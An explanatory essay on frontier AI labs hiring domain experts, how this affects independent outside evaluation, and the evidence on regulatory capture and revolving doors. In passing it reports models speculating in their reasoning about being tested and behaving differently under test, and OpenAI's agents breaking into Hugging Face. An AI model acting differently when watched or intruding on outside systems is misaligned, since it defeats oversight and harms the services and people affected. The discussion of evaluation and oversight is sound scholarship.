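# The movement of domain experts into AI labs and its effect on outside scrutiny

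## What outside scrutiny of an AI lab requires

On 23 July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Minutes later he said at a press conference that he would soon join the safety division of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) discussed his move alongside those of three economics professors, Alexander Imas, Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, whom Google and Anthropic had hired since May for their work on AI and jobs. All three companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Technology firms have recruited computer scientists and physicists for decades. The labs now also want domain experts, who specialize in fields other than building AI, such as economics, philosophy and public policy.

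Outside scrutiny of an AI lab happens when people whom the lab neither employs nor directs test, check or publicly dispute its claims. Domain experts are often best able to tell whether a lab's claims about their field are true. A labour economist, for example, can find a flaw in a study of AI and employment that a journalist would miss. If many of these experts take jobs at the labs, there may be too few left outside to scrutinise them.

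### What the labs claim, and who relies on it

The claims that matter most to outsiders are about what a model can do, how dangerous it is, and how it will affect jobs. A lab usually reports on the first two in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes the lab's tests and the risks it found. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, describes a typical procedure in which a lab's staff first assess the model's dangerous capabilities and then assess the safeguards meant to contain them. Testers will underestimate the capabilities if they prompt the model poorly, and will overestimate the safeguards if they don't try hard enough to break them.

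Claims about jobs reach the public faster. On the day of Tsimerman's announcement, Google released a report finding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated that conclusion in their headlines. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation studying AI and work, told Tiku that lawmakers hesitate to act without more data on the subject. Lawmakers therefore have reason to pay attention when a lab publishes data.

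*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. Few of them can check this themselves, and some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their cover.

In pre-deployment testing, a lab lets outsiders test a model before its release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early versions, and the teams examined, among other things, the model's ability to deceive, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Some testers work for private organisations and others for an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Official names vary. Britain has an AI Security Institute and the United States a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' international network, which joins nine countries and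 the European Union, has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American bodies found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

### Four requirements

Suppose a virologist reads in a system card that a new model gives no real help to an untrained person trying to grow a dangerous virus. To check the claim convincingly, she needs knowledge of the field, access to the model and its data, an income and career that do not depend on her findings, and freedom to publish them.

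A tester needs expertise in the subject because a model's answers are fluent whether or not they are right. Without it, she might mistake a useless protocol for a dangerous one, or dismiss a working shortcut because it looked odd. She also needs skill with the models themselves, or a colleague who has it, because red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, depends heavily on the testers' skill.

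Without access, even an excellent virologist learns little. With an ordinary account, she can test only the released model with its safeguards on, and she can't learn from a refusal what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators were in roughly this position in December 2025. They could send prompts and read answers, while a select few had early or privileged access. Reading answers has also become less informative because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, says a primary way to check for this is to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. This reasoning has included speculation about being tested in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An outsider who sees only the final answer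 may not know whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

The access outsiders need depends on the claim they are checking. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that the labs' records of how people use their products would not settle the argument about jobs. A worker's chats with ChatGPT do not show whether the employer is about to eliminate the job in a redesign, and learning that requires watching the employer. Outsiders who study this question may therefore be missing less than they think.

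Independence covers future income as well as present income. Our virologist might take no money from the lab but still hope to work there. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argued that many newcomers to that field want a lab job one day and correctly expect to lose the chance if they become known for criticising labs. That is one observer's impression, but Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at Harvard, similarly told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has a workable test for how much dependence is too much. The test, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes from METR's conflict-of-interest policy in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every conflict in full. Bak-Coleman doubts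 that the main evaluators would pass, since many of them share funders and former staff with the labs.

Outside reviewers also need to be free to publish what they find. If a virologist finds that a system card is wrong but has signed a contract that lets the lab decide what she may publish, the lab may fix the fault, but insurers and legislators will go on reading the original card. Contracts for privileged access are mostly confidential, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms of service forbade much safety research by outsiders, and that those who tested without a contract risked bans or even legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection.

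Some secrecy is reasonable here, because a full account of how she got the model to help would be useful to someone who wanted to do harm. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. Freedom to publish here means that evaluators can state their conclusions and show how they reached them, but leave out the dangerous details.

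These requirements conflict. The lab controls access, so an evaluator who wants more of it has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Rare knowledge makes an expert worth hiring. An expert who joins a lab keeps that knowledge and gains access, but gives up independence and often some freedom to publish.

### From hiring to uncaught errors

The worry about these moves is really a chain of four claims:

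1. Domain experts are moving into frontier labs.
2. They are moving because they expect AI to absorb much of their field's work.
3. The moves shrink the pool of qualified people outside.
4. Errors in the labs' claims then go uncaught.

People who voice the worry tend to treat these claims as one. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, argue that the flow of AI researchers out of universities threatens independent critique and ethical scrutiny. Chandar and Frazier (2026), two academics who stayed outside the labs while friends and colleagues joined them, fear in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society will lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. Both essays may be right, but each claim could be true and the next one false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

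The movement of experts into AI labs is the easiest point to establish, but only a count of arrivals and departures can show its scale. Famous appointments are a poor guide.

Tsimerman has been clear about his motives. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile published hours before his announcement, he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had already stopped taking graduate students because the career they would be training for might not exist. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports a second reason, which is that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and a lab the best place for him to work on it. Other experts have other inducements, including pay, stock options, data and computing power.

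Whether an economist left for stock options or out of despair about economics hardly matters for scrutiny today, because they are absent either way. The motive matters a good deal for scrutiny in ten years. Professors who expect their field to survive may come back, and their colleagues keep training successors in the meantime. Those who expect it to disappear stop training anyone, as Tsimerman has, so there will also be fewer future critics.

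It is hard to tell whether the pool of experts outside the labs is shrinking. Tsimerman had co-written a paper on how AI might kill most or all of humanity, but he made his career in number theory, so his move removed a potential outside evaluator more than a working one. He and the three economists are on leave from their universities and could return. People also leave the labs. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and then argued in *The Atlantic* that labs should run like nuclear plants.

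The pool of outside evaluators was already small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that only a few well-resourced organisations can conduct rigorous outside evaluations, so a handful of departures could weaken outside scrutiny. Some of the labs' recruits come from these organisations. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, before each joined OpenAI. They are two of the three safety researchers who wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026. Scrutiny can also weaken without any departures if the people who remain outside become more careful about what they say.

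The claim about uncaught errors matters most and is the hardest to test, because an error that nobody catches leaves no record. Theories of regulatory capture, in which public oversight comes to favour the industry it oversees, explain how such errors could survive, but they are not evidence that any did. Better evidence would come from cases in which outsiders tested a lab's claim, and from claims that later events proved wrong. The effect on scrutiny also depends heavily on how many people are needed to check a claim. One virologist with full access and freedom to investigate might be enough, while a hundred with ordinary user accounts would not be. If the problem is outsiders' lack of access, having more experts stay outside the labs would do little to improve scrutiny.

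### The case for experts inside

Defenders of the moves can argue that experts inside a lab see models earlier. Chandar and Frazier themselves observe that OpenAI's researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. An expert on staff can examine such a model while the lab can still change it, and she can catch errors in a draft system card before they mislead anyone. She may also do better research there. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay for people weighing such jobs, notes that many kinds of safety work benefit massively from direct access to a lab's models and infrastructure. One is testing a model and its safeguards against specific threats, which is the virologist's problem.

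Insiders can also improve outside scrutiny. Tomek Korbak, the third signatory of the October letter, was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some employees also speak up. According to the letter, 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition on pacing AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies.

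The letter also shows the weakness of relying on insiders, since Korbak and two colleagues wrote it a week after OpenAI fired them. They maintain that they acted within the company's norms at the time and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, though the matter is disputed. Even so, they had the access and expertise that the case for working inside depends on, and their first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors. A private correction, however good, is also of little use to an insurer or legislator who cannot know it happened.

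OpenAI has taken some steps toward allowing outside scrutiny. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

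## Theories of how an industry comes to influence those who check it

Economists usually trace the modern theory of regulatory capture to George Stigler of the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. The usual view had been that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

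Stigler treated an industry's influence over government as something it buys. A government can give an industry cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and enforce prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and resources such as campaign money. The public seldom mounts stronger opposition, because each voter loses too little to bother learning about the policy. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a head.

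Stigler's best example is trucking. In the early 1930s American railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck weights. He found stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short and trucks therefore threatened the railroads most. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

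### Hidden evidence

Unlike Stigler's politicians, who sell favours, people who check AI models can sell their silence about what they find. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published in a journal in 1991) models this problem with three parties: a firm, the agency that oversees it, and Congress, which relies on the agency for information.

The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress can see the firm's costs but can't tell how hard its managers are working to reduce them. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, work less and collect the same payment. Economists call this gain a rent. The agency investigates and sometimes finds hard evidence of the firm's type, which it can hide but can't forge. If it reports proof that the firm is efficient, Congress takes the rent away. An efficient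 firm would therefore pay the agency to report that it found nothing.

Buying silence is wasteful, however. Bribes are illegal, and a job offer or a favour is usually worth less to the official than it costs the firm. Let R be the rent, and suppose the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. The most it can deliver is then R/(1 + λ), so the agency will report honestly if Congress pays it a reward, s, that is at least as large:

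s ≥ R / (1 + λ)

If a regulator's silence is worth $10 million to a firm, and the firm must spend two dollars to give the regulator one dollar of benefit, the firm can provide at most $5 million in benefits. Congress must then offer the regulator $5 million for the evidence. If stricter rules on gifts and jobs raise the firm's cost to five dollars per dollar of benefit, $2 million is enough.

Because rewards are expensive, Congress also reduces the amount at stake. It gives a firm that appears inefficient weaker incentives to cut costs, which shrinks the rent that an efficient firm could earn by posing as inefficient. Nobody in the model pays a bribe, but because bribery is possible, the public still has to fund the agency's rewards and accept a less efficient industry. Finding no bribes is therefore poor evidence that an industry's influence is harmless.

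An AI evaluator that finds a failing safeguard is in a similar position. It could report that its tests were inconclusive, and few readers would suspect anything, because many honest tests are inconclusive. Among the rewards an industry can offer for concealment, Laffont and Tirole consider the hope of a future job more pervasive than bribery. They also mention personal relationships and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

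An overseer may also keep quiet out of fear. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, covers models of coercive pressure alongside models of revolving doors and of lobbying through information. In AI testing, the obvious threat is that a lab will deny testers access to its next model.

### Shared outlook and the problem of proof

Other overseers favor an industry without any hidden motive, because they have come to share its views. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) uses the idea to explain why American bank regulators spent most of the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis giving banks what they wanted, perhaps in the sincere belief that this was good for the public.

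Kwak argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they meet socially. In one of the laboratory experiments he cites, the experimenters called some participants "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. He also tells of a bank executive who, in 2010, mistook a visitor from the bank's regular regulator for an employee of the new consumer protection bureau, and was told, "No, I'm one of you."

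According to Kwak, these pressures matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, since people then rely on their impression of who is speaking. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. Bak-Coleman complains of shared funders and former colleagues, the sort of ties Kwak has in mind. But Kwak also says that officials at the Environmental Protection Agency tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and are harder to win over than bank regulators. Many AI evaluators chose their work because they worry about AI, which ought to protect them in the same way. However, safety researchers at the labs often have the same worry, so a sense of common mission could also draw the two groups together.

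It is very hard to tell cultural capture from honest agreement. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions always have more than one possible cause and that nobody collects data on things such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars have been far too quick to diagnose capture of any kind. Stigler recommended deducing a law's purpose from its effects, but almost every law benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. In his own trucking data, weight limits were also stricter in states with worse roads, as one would expect if governments were trying to protect those roads from heavy trucks.

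Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. To prove capture, a critic must define the public interest in terms that evidence could refute and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. The critic must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real cases.

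Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Stigler worried about industries that use rules to shut out rivals, while Carpenter and Moss think the more alarming cases of recent decades involve industries that get rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. If labs do influence their evaluators, the capture is likely to be both weak and corrosive, with evaluators still catching some faults but fewer than they could.

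A lab may recruit biosecurity experts simply because it wants safer models, and weaken outside scrutiny without meaning to. This is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent, but an error that goes unnoticed as a result does just as much harm. Concern about experts moving into labs could therefore be justified even if every accusation of capture is false.

### Leniency or rigour

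People usually worry that an evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab will go easy on it. De Chiara and Schwarz show in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* why a firm might prefer to reward leniency with a job rather than a bribe. A bribe has to stay secret, but current regulators can see where former ones work and learn that the firm rewards leniency. Nobody has to make an offer, because the expectation can become an industry norm. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who observed that contractors offered positions to officers who had shown appreciation for the industry's problems.

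Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that a regulator who wants an industry job may become more aggressive to show how capable she is, and that the skills she acquires to impress employers may also make her better at regulating. This is plausible for AI, since a lab that needs people to find weaknesses in its models will notice an outside evaluator who has just found one. *The revolving door*, a law article, suggests that regulators may also favour complex rules, because complexity increases the industry's need for people who understand them. An AI evaluator with this motive might recommend elaborate tests that do little for safety.

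Comparing evaluators who later joined labs with those who did not can't show whether the prospect of a job affects their rigour. The best evaluators probably find the most faults and also get the most job offers, so those who joined labs would look rigorous whatever effect the prospect had on them. Market reactions don't help much either. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that share prices rose when financial firms hired former regulators, but investors could have been pleased by the recruits' expertise or by the favours they had done.

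A better test would follow the same evaluators through a change in their prospects, such as a new rule that bars them from lab jobs for two years after they leave their posts. Once the rule takes effect, they should find more faults if hope of a job had made them lenient, and fewer if it had made them eager to show their skill. Ideally, another team with no prospect of lab jobs would test the same models, so that a change in the models is not mistaken for a change in the evaluators. It would also help to compare an evaluator's treatment of her future employer with her treatment of its rivals, because leniency meant to win a particular job should benefit only the lab that might offer it.

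Researchers would have to score the faults separately from the verdict, because an evaluator can be rigorous in finding faults and lenient in judging the overall risk. An ambitious evaluator can impress the lab's engineers by showing a clever way to break a safeguard in the technical appendix, and then please its management by calling the overall risk acceptable in the summary.

### When the checkers are scientists

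Economists developed these theories for agencies with legal powers, which most AI evaluators lack. METR and Apollo Research cannot fine a lab or stop a release, so they cannot grant the favours that industries seek from regulators in Stigler's theory. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency has its own budget for investigations and answers to a Congress that can reward it for bad news. A private evaluator has no equivalent of that Congress. It often relies on the lab for access, and nobody is obliged to reward it for reporting a fault. In the model's terms, the evaluator can offer the firm its silence, while s, the reward for honesty, may be little more than the evaluator's reputation.

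An evaluator can give a lab credibility. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. A lab might value a lenient outside review for the same reason. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney's letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have often cited it as proof that they did.

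The experts now joining labs mostly come from research communities, so the capture of scholars is a closer parallel than the capture of regulators. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales argued that economists should suspect themselves of the same susceptibility to capture that they see in regulators. Private company data gives an economist a great advantage over academic rivals, but to get it he needs a reputation for treating his sources nicely. Zingales found that papers with pro-management conclusions were more likely to appear in economics journals and to be cited. This fits his theory but doesn't prove it, since the papers may have been more convincing for other reasons.

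A firm can shape research by choosing who gets its data, without asking anyone to change a result. In The Politic's *An Interview with Luigi Zingales*, Zingales said that a company gives data only to people who study the aspects of its business it wants to promote, and he cited Uber's work with economists as an example. An AI lab could share usage records with economists who study how AI raises productivity and turn down those who study layoffs. The public would then get a misleading picture even if every published paper were accurate.

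### How many experts it takes

Even if nobody is captured, a false claim can survive because too few people are looking. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the size of the pool and the quality of access work together. Suppose a lab publishes a false claim, n outside experts examine it, and each has an independent probability p of spotting the error. The probability that all of them miss it is

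(1 − p)ⁿ

If each expert independently has a 10% chance of catching the error, thirty experts will all miss it about 4% of the time. If twenty of them leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining ten will miss it 35% of the time. Each departure raises the chance of a miss by more as the pool shrinks: losing one expert out of thirty adds half a percentage point, while losing one out of ten adds almost four.

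Experts' access can matter more than their number. If the lab lets outsiders see so little that p, each expert's chance of finding the error, falls to 0.02, thirty experts will miss it 55% of the time, and it would take more than 150 to bring that figure back to 4%. Ten experts with enough access to raise p to about 0.27 would do as well as the original thirty. Preventing experts from publishing has a similar effect to losing them. If contracts or caution keep them from publishing half of what they find, p is in effect 0.05, and the error will go unreported by thirty experts 21% of the time, about as often as by fifteen who could speak freely.

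The formula assumes that experts fail independently, which is seldom true. Virologists who trained in the same few laboratories may all forget to test the same shortcut. If they all work from records that the lab selected, none of them will be able to see an error in the selection. Shared funders can steer them away from the same questions. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports that funding tends to affect which questions academics choose and how they interpret the answers.

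Suppose there is a 20% chance that the error lies in a blind spot common to all the experts, and that otherwise each has the usual 10% chance of finding it. Thirty experts will now miss it 23% of the time rather than 4%, and adding more experts of the same kind can never reduce that figure below 20%. An outsider with different training, a different funder or her own data could therefore help more than another dozen experts who share the blind spot. Counting the experts lost can also mislead, since losing one unusual expert may do more damage than losing ten similar ones.

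The model also gives a rough measure of how many errors experts would have to prevent inside a lab to make up for their absence outside. When the pool of outside experts falls from thirty to ten with p at 0.1, the chance that an error survives rises roughly eightfold. The twenty who moved would have to stop about seven of every eight errors before publication to keep the number of uncaught errors the same. With p at 0.02, even thirty outsiders would miss most errors, so the twenty would need to stop only about one in three. The case for moving inside is thus strongest where outsiders have the least access. Labs decide how much access outsiders get, so they can do a lot to strengthen that case by limiting access.

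### Exit and voice

Whether experts inside a lab could stop so many false claims depends on what happens when they object. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the classic theory of such situations in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who might leave. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at once, which gives their complaints time to work.

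By this reasoning, an economist who disputes a figure in a draft report has more influence if the lab would struggle to replace her and she could easily go elsewhere. Scarce specialists are hard to replace, but some can leave more easily than others. Tsimerman and the three economists still have university posts to return to, so any of them could credibly threaten to resign. The threat would be less credible from someone who had given up a permanent post and would lose a large stock grant by leaving.

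Hirschman also noticed that exit can deprive an organisation of its best critics. He argued that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. The same could happen to a testing body if its most worried experts leave for the labs, where they hope to do more good. It could then happen to a lab if those experts resign in protest and leave behind colleagues who are less inclined to object.

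Experts who stay at a lab may find that their objections lose influence. Hirschman described how officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the Johnson administration came to be treated as official dissenters, whose predictable views were easy to discount. Colleagues could likewise discount an expert who always objects to the system card, while the lab continues to cite her presence as a sign that it takes her subject seriously.

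People can also leave and then speak out, as David Robinson did after he quit OpenAI. Hirschman thought this made particular sense when an organisation's output affects everyone, because people who leave still have to live with the results. A former employee can tell outsiders where to look, but what she knows about the models soon goes out of date. She is most useful for disputing claims the lab made while she was there.

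## Studies of revolving doors and paid auditors in other industries

Economists have tested both theories, leniency and skill-signalling, on credit analysts, patent examiners, government lawyers and bank supervisors, whose decisions leave a record. If the hope of a job makes staff lenient, they should go easy on the firms they later join. If it makes them eager to show their skill, as Che suggested, those who leave for industry should have been tougher than those who stay. Researchers have found both patterns, sometimes in the same people.

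### Leniency towards a future employer

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave to work for firms they have rated. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes former congressman Barney Frank, who said that the idea of an analyst criticising a firm she hopes to join "goes against what we know about human nature".

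Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, checked this by using other agencies as a benchmark. Suppose two agencies rate the same company, and an analyst at one of them is about to join it. If her rating rises relative to the other agency's, the company's finances can't easily explain the gap, because both agencies are judging the same finances. Departing analysts did inflate the ratings of their future employers before they left, and there was no sign that they inflated the ratings of other firms. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*

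Cornaggia and colleagues also compared the ratings with market measures of credit quality and found that the inflated ratings had become less informative. This helps test another explanation for the inflation, which is that an analyst might honestly admire a company, rate it highly and then want to work there. Comparing her rating with a second agency's controls for the company's finances but not for her opinion of them. If the analysts had seen something that others missed, their ratings should have become more informative.

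In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) compared the later careers of analysts who rated securitised debt, which is made by bundling loans together and selling shares in the bundle. She found that the investment banks underwriting this debt were more likely to hire accurate analysts. This fits skill-signalling, since banks that were rewarding favours would have hired generous analysts instead. On average, the analysts who moved rated their future employers' securities as accurately as anyone else's. But ProMarket reports that Kempf found these ratings began to get less accurate in the analysts' last year at Moody's, so a bank can evidently hire an analyst for her accuracy and still benefit from less accurate ratings just before she joins.

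The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. An examiner there decides whether to grant a patent and how broad it should be. Her supervisor must approve the decision but usually has little time to check it. Many examiners leave for law firms that file applications for inventors, and the filing firm's name is prominent on the correspondence examiners send. Tabakovic and Wollmann matched more than a million applications, decided between 2001 and 2015, to the examiners who handled them and to the firms those examiners later joined.

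Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not produce this result by picking strong applications from firms they liked. The result also holds when each examiner is compared only with herself and each firm only with itself, which rules out the explanation that generous examiners tend to join firms with good applications.

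A favourable opinion of one particular firm could still explain the result, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that an honest opinion would not produce. They found three:

- Examiners were also lenient to firms that might have hired them but didn't. Grant rates were 6% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer.
- Leniency followed the job market. The advantage enjoyed by future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
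- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, which is where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

The favoured patents were also broader and apparently worse. Examination usually adds about 65 words of limiting language to a patent's shortest independent claim, but examiners added 12 to 14 fewer words for firms that later hired them. These patents were also cited 21% to 27% less often by later patents than others were. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the lower rate suggests that the examiners were not merely recognising good inventions.

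Tabakovic and Wollmann think an unspoken understanding is more likely than an explicit bargain, and no bargain is necessary, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job. They don't recommend banning examiners from taking such jobs. A ban might deter talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a better job might make examiners work harder in general, an effect the study could not measure.

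### Tougher enforcement by people who later left

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, face a similar career choice, but the evidence on them mostly points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and the rest had gone elsewhere. The researchers judged the lawyers' effort by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Nearly all the cases were settled, so the share won would have been a poor measure of effort.

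SEC lawyers who later joined private firms collected more in cases that involved damages. Overall, they were no more or less likely to see criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. But lawyers hired by firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher, even though leniency should be greatest in this group because these firms have the most to gain from a friendly official. Compared with lawyers hired by a firm in the middle of the range of SEC specialisation, those hired by a firm three-quarters of the way up had collected 28% more in damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

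The lawyers who left may have been more able than their colleagues. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for education and experience and by modelling each lawyer's chance of leaving. They also argue that it matters little to the public whether ability or ambition produced the tougher enforcement. That is true when judging whether lawyers who leave did a poor job, but the distinction matters more when deciding whether to restrict their moves, because a ban might remove the ambition but would leave the ability.

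A more serious gap is that the study covers enforcement only after the SEC has filed a civil case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could recommend much earlier that the SEC drop an investigation, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found none. They did find some weaker enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, though only on some measures. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight, which no one can observe directly.

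Bank regulators have also tended to leave at times of tough enforcement. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, other federal banking agencies or state regulators, and followed their careers from 1988 to 2013. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks gave jobs in return for leniency. More people also joined the regulators at such times, which suggests that they came to learn the rules and then sold that knowledge to banks.

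Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve", and it is a weak test of leniency. They counted moves and enforcement actions by state and year, so they couldn't tell whether any particular examiner had been lenient with the bank that hired her. A wave of bad loans might lead regulators to take more enforcement actions and banks to hire more people who understand regulators, without either group responding to the other. The study also relied on CVs from a networking website, so it missed people who never posted one, especially older workers.

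The study has stronger evidence on who leaves and when. Regulators lost more staff to the private sector when the economy was doing well, and more educated staff left sooner. About 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Shorter stays would have left the agencies with less experienced staff even if nobody did a favour for a future employer.

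Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found a similar pattern among senior federal regulators. Those who moved between government and industry oversaw more rules and took more enforcement actions than colleagues who didn't. But the rules they managed were more complex, which could mean that the most capable people got the hardest jobs, or that regulators who hope to move favour complex rules.

### What the hiring firms do afterwards

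A firm might hire a former regulator to reward a past favour or to gain her expertise. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster tried to distinguish these motives by following financial firms before and after they hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, the sample covered 994 listed firms, and 31% of them had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management.

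On the day a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator from an agency that oversaw it, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also reduced their debt relative to their size, and some cut dividends. Hiring a former regulator from an agency that did not oversee the firm, or an executive with no regulatory experience, had no such effect. These results suggest that firms often hired regulators to help them manage risk, perhaps after pressure from the agency.

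A firm might hire a former regulator as part of an existing plan to become safer, in which case the hire would reflect the change rather than cause it. Banks did not become less risky when their chief executives gained regulatory experience through election to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. Shive and Forster found scant evidence of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before and after a hire, but they could observe only enforcement that agencies made public. They conclude that any trading of favours is not flagrant.

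This study is the best evidence from another industry in favour of experts working inside the labs. Unlike the studies of ratings and patents, it measures a change in the hiring firms' behaviour, but it does not measure how the agencies fared without the people who left.

### Why the results conflict

The studies that found leniency and those that found toughness mostly made different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann, like Cornaggia and colleagues, compared how a person treated her future employer with how she treated other firms. The SEC study mainly compared people who left with people who stayed. A lawyer who was tough on nine defendants and lenient with a tenth, whose law firm she later joined, would still look tough on average.

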